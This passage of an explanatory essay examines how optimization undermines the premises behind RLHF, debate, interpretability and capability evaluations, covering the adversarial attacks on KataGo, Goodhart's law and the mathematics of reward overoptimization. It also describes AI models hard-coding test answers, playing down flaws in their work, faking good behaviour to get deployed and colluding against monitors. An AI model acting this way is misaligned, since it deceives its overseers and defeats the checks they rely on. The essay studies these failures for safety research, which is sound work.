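# Which premises behind RLHF, debate, interpretability and dangerous-capability evaluations does optimization push against?

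## What does it mean for optimization to push against a safety premise?

Developers use AI safety techniques to try to make an AI system behave as they intend, or to find out when it does not. Four of the best known are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), debate, interpretability and dangerous-capability evaluations. In RLHF, people compare pairs of a model's outputs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those comparisons, then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and training rewards the side that persuades the judge. Interpretability researchers look for signs of what a model knows or is trying to do in the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether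 a model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network or help someone make a pathogen, and developers commonly count a low score as a reason to release the model.

Each technique relies on an argument that a good result means safety, and that argument holds only if its premises are true. For RLHF, one premise is that the reward model's scores rise with what people want. For a capability evaluation, one premise is that the model has shown what it can do. Some premises may simply turn out to be wrong, like any engineering assumption. Others raise a further worry, because some process in or around the system does better when they are false.

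Optimization means any process that goes through options and keeps the ones that do best on some measure. Training a neural network does this by adjusting the network step by step toward a higher score. Natural selection is also optimization, and so is an engineer's trying forty settings and keeping the best. The measure is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and optimization favors whatever scores well on the proxy, whether or not people want it. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, a 2024 LessWrong forum post by the pseudonymous writer quetzal_rainbow, describes an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected groups of insects for low numbers of adults. Some populations became less fertile, as one might expect, but others took longer to mature, and others ate more of their own eggs and larvae.

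### Yudkowsky's password file

In AI safety, the usual source for the idea that premises come under pressure is *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue published in November 2017 by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI alignment. In it, a security professional named Coral tries to explain to Amber, a philanthropist, why secure software is much harder to write than software that merely works.

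Coral imagines a program that takes one kilobyte of input per session. A kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, the bad inputs are only about one in 10²³⁰⁰, and a program that receives a billion random inputs a second will not meet one before the end of the universe. But an attacker who understands the program does not choose inputs at random, and may be able to construct a bad one directly. Amber concludes that the trouble lies in facing a clever opponent. Coral replies that the adversary matters less than the optimization, which she describes as the presence of "systematic, nonrandom forces strongly selecting for particular outcomes".

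The password example shows what a designer can do about it. A computer has to check passwords, and a cautious programmer who keeps them in a file will try to hide the file in a protected part of the disk. Amber suggests encrypting the file and hiding the key somewhere else. Coral asks why she wouldn't hide seven keys in seven places. The extra keys would add little protection because the hiding places do not fail independently. An attacker who has found the encrypted file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and can then find the remaining keys with little more effort.

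A better design stores no passwords. It stores a one-way hash of each, the output of a function that is easy to compute and, so far as anyone knows, infeasible to run backwards. At login the computer hashes what the user typed and compares the two hashes. Somebody who reads the file still has nothing that the system will accept as a password. The argument for the system's security no longer relies on the statement "nobody can read this file", or on the programmer being cleverer than the attacker. Coral would still protect the file in case the hash turns out to be breakable.

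Yudkowsky's more general point is that confidence in a system rests on a story about why it is safe, and that story rests on assumptions. He says a good designer looks for assumptions to remove, especially those that could come under a lot of pressure. *Security Mindset*, LessWrong's reference page on the subject, says that an argument for security should have few assumptions, each very certain, and should end in a guarantee worth having. Having fewer assumptions is not always better, though, and Coral concedes that two true ones are better than one false one.

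Coral also wants the assumptions stated as neutral facts, without words like "hard" and "enough" that presuppose the desired result. "Nobody can guess the password" becomes two claims, that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (it is as unpredictable as 50 coin tosses) and that no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. Fifty bits correspond to about 1.1 quadrillion equally likely passwords, so a trillion guesses would find a given one less than 0.1% of the time. The trillion-try limit assumes at most one try per second on each connection, an attack shorter than a month and fewer than 300,000 simultaneous connections, which together allow about 780 billion tries. Stating the assumptions this way makes the weak spots easier to see. An attacker cannot lower the entropy of a password that someone has already chosen, but can rent more machines to open more connections.

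Yudkowsky applies the habit to AI. When someone told him that an AI system was unlikely to improve itself dangerously fast overnight, he replied that the design should not depend on that guess. He said the system should measure its own improvement and, past some threshold, suspend itself until a programmer has checked the progress.

### The arithmetic of search

Suppose that one output in a million violates some premise, for example because the reward model badly misjudges its quality. If outputs are drawn independently, the chance of at least one violation among n of them is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^n. That is about 0.1% for a developer who looks at 1,000 ordinary outputs, and about 99.995% for a search over ten million candidates. These figures are illustrative, since real searches rarely draw candidates independently.

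Meeting a violation does no harm by itself. Ten million candidates contain about ten violations on average, and everything then depends on how those ten score. If the reward model's mistakes run downward, so that it undervalues good answers, the search passes over them. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the score, the search ends on a violation about one time in a million, no more often than chance. But if the mistakes run upward, and the misjudged answers score above every sound one, the search returns a misjudged answer almost every time it contains one. The rate of violations among outputs in general has stayed at one in a million throughout. (Reward models do fail in this way under heavy training, an effect that researchers call overoptimization.)

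In *Optimization Amplifies* (2018), Scott Garrabrant considers random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single draw exceeds 4 about 0.003% of the time (he gives 0.006%, which also counts draws below -4), but the largest of a million draws exceeds 4 practically always. His next example draws numbers evenly between 0 and 1 and keeps the one farthest from 0.499. With ten draws, the winner may lie near either end. With a million, it almost certainly lies next to 1, because 1 is slightly farther from 0.499 than 0 is. If the reference point is 0.501 instead, the winner almost certainly lies next to 0. An error of 0.002 in a proxy therefore reverses the result of a strong search, though it hardly affects a weak one.

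Garrabrant adds that this holds for any kind of optimization, with or without hostile intent. People dispute whether anything in AI training counts as an adversary, but the arithmetic does not depend on the answer.

### Assumptions are not doors

An obvious objection to talk of pressure on premises is that a premise is either true or false, and pushing on it can't change that. quetzal_rainbow raises this objection in the December 2023 post *Where Does Adversarial Pressure Come From?*: if all of a developer's security assumptions are true, including the assumption that the list of assumptions is complete, the developer is safe, so only false assumptions bring danger.

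That is correct, but it leaves open which statement has to be true. "The reward model ranks better answers above worse ones" can be read in at least two ways. It may describe typical answers, like those in a random sample, or the answers that the optimizer selects from millions of candidates. Both claims have a settled truth value, and the first can be true while the second is false. A developer who checks a random sample gathers evidence for the first claim, but RLHF depends on the second, because the trained model produces selected answers.

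Optimization can also make a true premise false when the premise is about the model itself. Suppose researchers have a detector that recognizes deception from a model's internal activity, and developers then train the model so that the detector doesn't flag it. The premise that deception produces a certain pattern of activity in this model may have been true when training began, but training may result in a model that deceives with a different pattern.

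quetzal_rainbow's own reply to the objection goes by way of learning. An AI system's basic task is to find out what is true. If a security assumption is false, a better learner is more likely to come upon that fact, or upon something that follows from it, and to act accordingly. From this comes a test that developers can put to any premise: if it were false, would we want the system to be less capable? Where the answer is yes, capability and safety are pulling in different directions, and quetzal_rainbow calls the situation adversarial whether or not anybody in it has bad intentions.

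The test works well on the examples so far. If the hidden password file is readable, its owner would like attackers to be less skilled. If the reward model overvalues some rare answers, its developer would like the model in training to be worse at finding them. But the test also picks out premises that optimization doesn't push against. Suppose an AI system's emergency cut-off depends on a relay that has corroded unnoticed. Everyone would prefer the system to be weaker, yet nothing gained from the corrosion; a more capable system just makes the accident worse. A commenter on the 2024 post came close to this point, saying that a reactor or an aircraft control system built on a false assumption can do great harm without understanding anything. quetzal_rainbow answered that the relevant assumptions are about the learning system and its properties. That narrows the claim, but a more capable model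 can also do more harm when one of those assumptions is false.

So the test serves as a first screen, and the definition depends on who or what gains. A premise is *adversarially loaded*, or loaded for short, when some optimization process gains by making it false while the check still appears to pass. "Making it false" covers both routes above, picking out the cases for which the premise fails and altering the fact it describes. The condition about the check excludes obvious failures. A reward model that crashed on long answers, for example, would break a premise of RLHF, but the developers would notice the same day. A loaded premise tends to fail quietly, because the optimizer gains nothing from failures that the check catches.

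An *unpressured* premise may be just as false as a pressured one, but no optimization process gains by making it false. Garrabrant's essay opens with a pure example. The number 82,000 consists only of zeros and ones when written in base 2, 3, 4 or 5. Nobody knows whether any number above 1 does the same in every base from 2 to 6. A rough probability estimate suggests that none exists, and a search through all numbers of up to 2,000 digits has found none. Garrabrant remarks that it would be better to destroy the world only if such a number exists than to accept a 1% chance of destroying it. A commenter objected that the example undercuts his case for mathematical rigour, because a superintelligence could not make such a number exist. The objection has some force against Garrabrant, and it also shows why the two kinds of premise call for different treatment, since an ordinary estimate is good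 enough for a premise that nothing selects against.

Cryptography is a mixed case. RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, publishes one key for encrypting messages and keeps another private for decrypting them. The published key logically determines the private one. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* notes that the scheme assumes only that attackers lack the computing power to work out the private key. Attackers can't change how hard the underlying mathematical problem is, so that part of the premise is not under pressure. But they can choose which key to attack. Someone with a list of a million public keys can target one generated by faulty software, and the general hardness of the problem doesn't protect that key's owner. The scheme is safe only if the keys an attacker would pick are also hard to break, which is why careful random key generation matters as much as the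 mathematics. Optimization can therefore push against part of a premise even when the premise's truth value is fixed, and asking who chooses the case is the way to find that part.

### KataGo

Go demonstrates this clearly because its rules settle who won, so there is no dispute about whether a program failed. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Users can set how many positions, or "visits", it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, it plays far above the best humans.

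Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. This adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see the weights. Their first adversary needed only 0.13% of KataGo's training compute, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting KataGo to pass too early. The team then gave KataGo a hard-coded rule against premature passing, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

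They repeated the attack against the patched program, and the new adversary found a different strategy. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. This adversary was trained with about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original program at 4,096 visits a move. Even at ten million visits a move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

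The adversary plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo because KataGo wrongly evaluates whether the ring will survive. KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A strong player on the team learned the trick from the game records and used it without computer help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

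The premise "KataGo can tell whether its stones will live" is true of nearly every position that arises in normal play. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness. Exploiting it took an opponent that gained when the premise failed and could search for positions where it did.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games, 0.08% at first, from ring positions. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but it recovered after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested that defence at greater length, along with two others. One was nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns learning. The other used a different type of neural network, in case the blind spot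 came from KataGo's network processing the board locally. In the table, the result for the May 2023 network comes from Wang and colleagues, and the rest come from Tseng and colleagues.

| Defended program | New attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | ring capture, altered | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023, same method | ring capture, altered | 65% at 4,096 visits |
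| KataGo, December 2023, same method | "gift" attack, with no ring | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024, same method | larger ring | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | ring capture, last attacker in the series | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | ring capture, attacker trained separately | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
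| New program with a vision transformer network | ring capture, altered | 78% at 65,536 visits |

None of the defences held against a newly trained attacker, and most of the successful attacks were variants of the same ring, which human players easily distinguish from a safe position. The defences still gave some protection. Any fixed attack was easy to defend against. The attacker trained separately against the nine-round program needed less than 5% of that program's compute, but it stalled once the program searched deeply. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same experiments by the non-profit research group FAR.AI, adds that the attack's 65% win rate against the December 2023 network fell to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that far more training of this sort could make KataGo impractical to exploit. The newest network that either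 team attacked dates from May 2024, so that possibility remains open.

Defences look stronger when they are tested only against old attacks. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, built a hybrid network that cut the original adversary's success from 70.4% to 23.9% over 720 games that began from prepared ring positions. They did not train a new adversary against it. Judging by the other defences, the lower figure is little guide to what an attacker who adapts would achieve. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar sequence outside games, in neural networks that correct errors in quantum computers. Hardening one such network cut an attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but an attacker retrained from scratch then found a different weak point.

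FAR.AI, where several of the KataGo attackers worked, argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that most alignment methods rely on a helper, such as a reward model or an auditing tool, to train or check the main system, and that the main system may exploit the helper much as the adversary exploited KataGo. FAR.AI rates this risk, subjectively by its own account, as high for learned reward models and debate, where the main system is trained to get a better score from the helper. It rates the risk as low to medium for auditing tools, a group that includes interpretability. The KataGo adversary trained against a frozen opponent with no limit on practice games. A policy in RLHF trains against its reward model under fairly similar conditions, while a model that is audited only once, after training, gets no practice against the audit.

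## Where would the pressure come from if nobody is attacking?

The researchers who beat KataGo were trying to beat it. Nobody at an AI company is trying to make a chatbot beat its own reward model, and ordinary AI development often has no attacker. But even in the Go experiments, the program that exploited KataGo was a neural network trained to win, and it didn't need to understand what it was doing.

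Pressure on a safety premise can come from the training signal, from the people who decide which models to keep, or from the model itself.

### Training, selection and strategy

*Training pressure* comes from the signal that adjusts the model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example about answer length. Suppose that informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model trained on human comparisons may then learn to treat length as a sign of quality. If the policy, the model in training, writes two equally informative answers and pads one to twice the length, the reward model scores the padded one slightly higher, and the training algorithm makes padding slightly more likely. After many such steps, the answers are longer but no better. This can happen without the policy having any intentions or knowing that a reward model exists, as long as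 its answers vary in length.

*Selection pressure* arises when people keep whatever passes a check. A company might have twenty versions of a model, each of which misbehaves on 5% of requests. If it tests each version on 100 prompts, the expected number of failures is five per version. But if failures are independent, there is a 53% chance that at least one version fails once or not at all. The company will be inclined to release that version, with a measured failure rate of 1% or less. Again, the model does nothing to bring this about. Because all the versions are equally bad, the company only ends up overconfident. It would be worse off if one version misbehaved mainly on requests that the test left out, because the company would tend to choose that version.

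*Strategic pressure* comes from a model that understands the check and acts to influence its result. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a LessWrong post, illustrates the idea with a prison. The guards begin to watch one of the office blocks where prisoners work, and punish anyone who digs a tunnel there. The prisoners dig in the next block instead. To exert this kind of pressure, a model has to recognize the check, or at least suspect it, work out which behaviour changes the result, and want something that depends on that result.

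Evasion alone doesn't show which source produced it. If a training signal penalizes digging in only one of two blocks, training can produce a model that digs in the other, even if no planning was involved. Developers who find that a model misbehaves only where nobody was looking would need further evidence, such as what information the model had, before calling the misbehavior strategic.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

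In 1975 Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone relies on them for control. Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (December 2017) divides this effect into four mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives simple mathematical models of them. In these models, a regulator wants a goal G to be high but can observe only a proxy M, and accepts every case where M exceeds a threshold.

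*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect of noise. If M = G + error, the cases with the highest M tend to have both a high G and a large positive error. When G and the error are independent bell curves of equal width centred on zero, a case that scores 4 has an expected true value of only 2. The regulator should still choose the highest score but expect the true value to be lower. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this kind is apparently the easiest to overcome, since Bayes' rule supplies the correction, but applying the rule requires knowing how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also analyses M = G + error and finds only a weak effect when the errors follow a bell curve. If very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal (both following power laws, say), M and G can be negatively correlated among the top scores. A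 regulator who chooses the highest score then does worse, on average, than one who chooses a somewhat lower score.

In *extremal* Goodhart, the search goes beyond the range where anyone has checked the proxy. Among people of ordinary height, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 m) and needed leg braces to walk. Garrabrant also gives a geometrical example, in which M and G are correlated but only points within a certain distance of the centre of the plot are allowed. If someone draws points at random and keeps the one with the highest M, that point will at first tend to have a high G too. With enough draws, however, the chosen point lies where the edge of the disc crosses the M axis, and its G is only average. Garrabrant's remedy is to stop short of the extreme, for example by quantilization, which picks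 at random among the top few per cent of options.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Garrabrant's example is a person who wants to be taller and takes up basketball. He wrote in 2017 that he couldn't think of a good example from AI, but padded answers are now one. Causal Goodhart doesn't occur when the regulator only chooses among existing cases. If the longer essays in a finished pile tend to be more informative, a teacher who picks the longest still gets informative ones, but a teacher who announces a prize for length beforehand does not.

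*Adversarial* Goodhart needs another agent with a goal of its own. Aspiring professional basketball players, for example, might lie about their height. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the regulator's score is the regulator's goal plus an irrelevant trait X. The agent knows this and favours cases in which its own goal multiplied by X is large. If X averages zero, that product has no correlation with the agent's goal over all cases, so the agent's choices look pointless. But the regulator accepts only cases with high scores, which tend to have a high X. Among those cases the product is correlated with the agent's goal, so the regulator's selection ends up serving the agent.

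An incentive can also turn someone into an adversary. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, the British authorities paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. The breeders understood how the payments worked and stood to gain from them, but they needn't have opposed the authorities.

| Kind of failure | What separates the proxy from the goal | Main source of pressure |
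|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores include favourable errors | Training or selection |
| Extremal | The search leaves the range where the proxy worked | Training, or selection among very many candidates |
| Causal | Something raises the score without serving the goal | Training |
| Adversarial | An agent makes high scores serve its own goal | Strategic |

The match is loose because the taxonomy sorts failures partly by how the proxy breaks, while the three sources sort them by where the pressure comes from. An agent that games a check can do so through any of the other mechanisms, for example by steering the regulator toward extreme cases. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that "adversarial" is too broad a category, and notes that its definition refers to agents while the definitions of regressional and extremal Goodhart are statistical. This difference is useful for judging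 a safety premise, because the statistical kinds can occur with any model, however simple, while the adversarial kind depends on what the model knows and wants. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left adversarial Goodhart out of its results because it did not consider the models of 2022 capable of it, and warned that the results might stop holding once models were.

### The planner and its grader

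Researchers have argued for years about whether a capable model would add strategic pressure of its own. One side reasons from how planning works. An agent that plans needs a way to propose plans and a way to grade them, and the grader will make some errors. A planner that searches for the highest grade is therefore partly searching for the plans that the grader overrates most. This requires no hostility toward the grader, because a plan that exploits an error gets a better grade than one that doesn't.

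The alignment researcher Alex Turner accepts this argument but draws an unusual conclusion from it. In a 2022 essay with Garrett Baker, he imagined a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could raise him to care about working hard or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard. At first, both upbringings produce the same behaviour. Then the boy who cares about her evaluations notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously rates plans involving the teacher more highly, so the boy puts less effort into schoolwork and spends more time near the gym. As he grows more intelligent, he finds stranger flaws in her judgment, and eventually his schoolwork stops mattering. A boy who cares about working hard has no reason to look for plans that exploit those flaws.

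Turner thinks any design that sets a planner to maximize a grade is doomed. He points out that the trouble appears even if the task is petting dogs or playing tic-tac-toe, and infers that it comes from the design and not from the difficulty of human values. He thinks designers should instead build agents that want the intended outcome itself. His claim covers only what motivates a trained agent, and he explicitly excludes the use of a grader to train a network.

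Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, objects to an earlier step in the argument, the comparison with computer security. Security engineers face intelligent opponents who study their defences, whereas mathematical laws, not an adversary, govern how a network learns. Pope grants that a misaligned AI system, once it existed, would "think back" at its developers, who would then need a security engineer's habits. But he takes the research question to be how to avoid training such a system, and he sees enormous progress on it. Networks first trained on large amounts of text tend to generalize sensibly from a limited training signal, while earlier ones relied on shortcuts.

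One respondent accepted most of this but disputed its importance, and argued that even if training is neutral, it can find a network that isn't, because it searches for whatever network does well on a given objective and data set. Developers therefore have to think about opponents when they choose the objective. Pope's side can answer that strong optimization toward a score doesn't produce a system that pursues the score. Developers trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, very hard to predict text, yet when asked to choose its own training data, it doesn't pick the text that is easiest to predict.

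Other critics of the security comparison stress how well machine learning systems tolerate changes. One flipped bit can crash an ordinary program, but a network will usually still work after engineers double its size or delete some of its weights at random. This is true, but it doesn't answer the planner argument, which is about inputs that a search has picked out. When a defender of the comparison listed successful attacks on image classifiers and Go programs, a critic replied that these were not examples of misalignment, meaning AI systems with the wrong goals. The critic was right, but the attacks still show that a search can find errors in evaluators, which is all the planner argument requires.

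The two camps agree more than their tone suggests. Both want to avoid creating a powerful adversary, though they disagree about how hard that is. In the comments on *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, one participant proposes that developers aim never to face powerful adversarial optimization. A detector meant to stop adversarial systems from arising would have no strong adversary working against it, but it would need a very low failure rate, because one random failure could let an adversary appear. Another participant replies that Yudkowsky, whose dialogue popularized the security comparison, also thinks most of the difficulty lies in not building the adversary.

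### Diamonds and liemonds

Two LessWrong commenters, one defending the planner argument and the other sceptical of it, discussed at length an example in which developers want an AI system that makes diamonds. Training has given the system a value function, which assigns a number to each situation it might bring about. The function mistakenly scores "liemonds", clever fakes that take far fewer resources to make, as highly as diamonds. An agent could therefore score many times higher by making liemonds than by making diamonds.

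The defender expected a capable agent to discover this, since its planner searches for whatever raises the number. The agent values diamonds and liemonds alike and has no way of knowing that its makers don't, so it wouldn't be cheating by its own standards.

The sceptic replied that this gets the agent's motive wrong. In training, the agent earned rewards for real diamonds, so training strengthened ways of thinking that lead to real diamonds, such as studying geology. The agent uses its planner to find ways to get diamonds, not ways to make its value function return a large number, much as someone who wants a million dollars doesn't look for a way to be convinced they have it. Nor would the agent make liemonds by accident, because the steps for making them differ from the steps for getting diamonds.

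The defender thought the comparison with self-deception missed the point, and that a better one would be an agent that values counterfeit money as highly as real money. It would print notes and be satisfied, and only its makers would be disappointed. Intelligent agents also think of things they have never been rewarded for. Someone who cares about saving lives may think of freezing people's heads so that a computer can run their minds later, even though they have only ever known ordinary human lives.

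They then turned to particular designs to find out where they differed. One design draws an entire future history h with probability

P(h) = exp(U(h)/T) / Σ exp(U(h′)/T),

where U(h) is the value the agent gives to that history, the sum runs over all possible histories h′, and T is a small number called the temperature. Suppose an honest history has value 10 and a history full of liemonds has value 12. At T = 1 the agent is about 7 times as likely to draw the liemonds, and at T = 0.1 about 485 million times. The sceptic agreed that this agent would need a value function without exploitable errors, but denied that anyone could or should build it. A realistic agent can't weigh every possible history. It draws a limited number of candidates from a generator that past successes have shaped, then picks a good one.

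For example, someone who searches all possible pictures for the one that a face detector rates highest will probably end up with a meaningless pattern. The sceptic was willing to bet that someone who instead draws 10,000 pictures from a program that generates realistic faces, and keeps the five that the detector rates highest, will get faces. The defender granted that mild selection can be safe. Taking the best of 10,000 applies a little over 13 bits of optimization (2 to the power 13.3 is about 10,000), which does no harm if reaching a bad candidate takes more bits than that. Their disagreement is therefore partly about the amount of optimization.

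The sceptic and the defender did not settle whether the problem arises in a more common design, in which one network chooses actions, another estimates how good they are, and training adjusts the chooser according to the estimates. The sceptic argued that the chooser learns only from situations it has been in. If it never made counterfeit money in training, the estimator never gave that action a high score, so training never reinforced it. The defender replied that the chooser also picks up the estimator's weaknesses. If the estimator overrates blue diamonds, the chooser will learn to favour blue and may use blue paint when it finds some. The defender saw no reason why the chooser's imperfections should cancel out the estimator's so neatly.

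The defender's case assumes that the agent searches for plans the evaluator rates highly, even when the rating is wrong, and that it searches widely enough to find the evaluator's errors. The sceptic's case assumes that the rewards were right in the situations training covered, so that the agent came to want diamonds, and that the agent keeps making plans similar to those that worked before. The sceptic claimed only that achieving this isn't a contest with an opponent, not that anyone knows how to do it.

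### Fitness-seeking models

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has since taken a position between the two. Its *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, which Alex Mallen published in May 2026, starts from the observation that current models routinely take unintended actions to score well. For example, they write the expected answers to tests directly into their code, train on test data and play down problems in their work. Mallen calls a model *fitness-seeking* if its motives centre on doing well in training and evaluations. These motives include the desire for reward on the current task, which researchers had discussed before, but also others, such as wanting each action reinforced or wanting to be deployed. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers*, from January 2026, had argued that motives other than reward on the current task are just as plausible.

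A capable reward-seeking model can exert strategic pressure because it reasons about the check and tries to pass it. It differs from the *schemer*, the AI adversary that safety researchers usually have in mind, which fakes good behaviour in pursuit of one long-term goal that all its copies share. Each copy of a reward-seeking model seeks reward for its own task, and would readily report another copy's misconduct if that earned it reward. Mallen expects many such models to be easy to satisfy, and expects developers to notice them early because they act for immediate results and can't wait for a better moment.

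Some premises are therefore safer than they would be with a schemer. Developers who use one copy of a model to monitor another rely on the premise that the monitor will report what it sees. A reward-seeking monitor has no obvious reason to keep quiet, though it might if it expected the other copy's attack to pass inspection, or if someone credibly promised it a reward later. But the premise that work is good if it looks good is no safer, because such a model optimizes only for looking good to whoever checks. Mallen calls the result Potemkin work and considers it perhaps the biggest danger of fitness-seeking. He expects it to harm safety research more than capabilities research, where benchmarks catch more of the bad work.

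Selection can make the problem worse. When developers discard or retrain models that visibly misbehave, they keep the ones that score well and look fine on inspection, including models that hide whatever might prevent their release. Redwood Research has proposed a behavioural selection model, which predicts an AI's motives by identifying which motives would lead to their own selection. A competent AI with a long-term goal has a reason to behave in whatever way gets it deployed, because deployment gives it influence. Schemers therefore do well under this kind of selection too. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* concedes that the approach leaves out an important factor, how a system's own reflection affects what it wants.

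Mallen describes his analysis as speculative, and the behaviour he starts from doesn't establish the motive. A commenter on the earlier work pointed out that training favours a general desire to do well only if that desire is easier to learn than a jumble of habits that would earn the same scores. A model with only the habits would still hard-code its tests, but because of training pressure rather than strategy.

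### When the check is also the objective

Most of this dispute is about a trained model's goals and what it will do to achieve them. Turner's essay and the sceptic's replies give reasons to doubt that a model will look for errors in its overseers' checks, and Mallen's work suggests that the answer depends on the check. None of them shows that training won't reinforce behaviour that exploits such errors. Turner set that question aside, and the sceptic assumed that training had rewarded real diamonds. That kind of assumption is false when a reward model overrates padded answers, because training then strengthens padding whatever the policy's goals are.

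Pope's point about learning from text bears on training pressure as a matter of degree. A policy that already writes sensible answers starts its search among outputs that the reward model scores fairly accurately, much like the program that generates realistic faces. How far training moves the policy away from those outputs depends on how strongly developers optimize for reward.

Training puts pressure on a check's premises when the check's result feeds back into the objective, as a reward model's score does in RLHF and a judge's verdict does in debate. A probe (a small classifier that reads a property such as deception from a model's internal activity) avoids this pressure if the developer runs it only once, on a finished model. Its premises still come under pressure if the developer tries many models and keeps the one that passes, or if the model has information about the probe and goals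 that depend on the result.

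## What does RLHF assume about its reward model and its raters?

The mathematics of RLHF shows where training pressure on the reward model leads, and which premises it bears on.

### From comparisons to an objective

Developers start with a language model trained to follow instructions by imitating human-written answers. Raters then see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a data set of such choices. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer. It was more up to date, but also longer and more careful in tone. The data record only which answer won, so the reward model has to learn from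 many such pairs which qualities raters like.

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns these choices into scores. It assumes that every answer has a reward r, and that a rater picks answer A over answer B with probability

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

An answer that leads by 1 point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 2 points wins 88%. Developers adjust the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under this formula. They usually build the reward model by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them.

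In the last step, developers train the policy to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to a prompt, and π₀(y) is the probability under the reference model, normally the model before this step. The KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and large when the policy often gives answers that the reference model almost never would. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for moving away.

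### The exponential tilt

For a single prompt, this problem has an exact solution. Raising π(y) slightly changes the objective at the rate r(y) − β(1 + ln(π(y)/π₀(y))). At the best policy, the rate must be the same for every answer, since otherwise the policy would gain by shifting probability from an answer with a lower rate to one with a higher rate. Setting the rates equal and solving for π gives

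π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is therefore the reference distribution multiplied by exp(reward/β), which researchers call an exponential tilt. With β = 0.1, an answer that scores 0.2 higher than another has its odds against that answer multiplied by about 7.4.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) applies the tilt to a prompt with three possible answers. The reference model gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. Their acceptability, the chance that each is what the user needs, is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. The reward model combines acceptability (weight 0.6) with an irrelevant feature (weight 0.4) on which the bad answer scores very high. The resulting rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the bad answer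 narrowly scores highest. Gans proves what happens as β shrinks to zero, and the formula also gives the results for intermediate values of β.

| β | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Bad answer | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.02 | 90% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.622 | 0.850 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
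| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.002 | 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% | 0.640 | 0.401 |

Under the reference model, reward and acceptability correlate at about 0.88, so a developer who checked the reward model on ordinary answers would be satisfied with it. Mild training mostly moves probability from the mediocre answer to the good one. But once β falls below about 0.008, the policy is worse than the untrained model, even though average reward has risen in every row.

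The argument that RLHF produces a well-behaved model needs at least these premises:

| Premise | What gains if it is false | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer the answer that is actually better | A policy whose answers look better than they are | Training |
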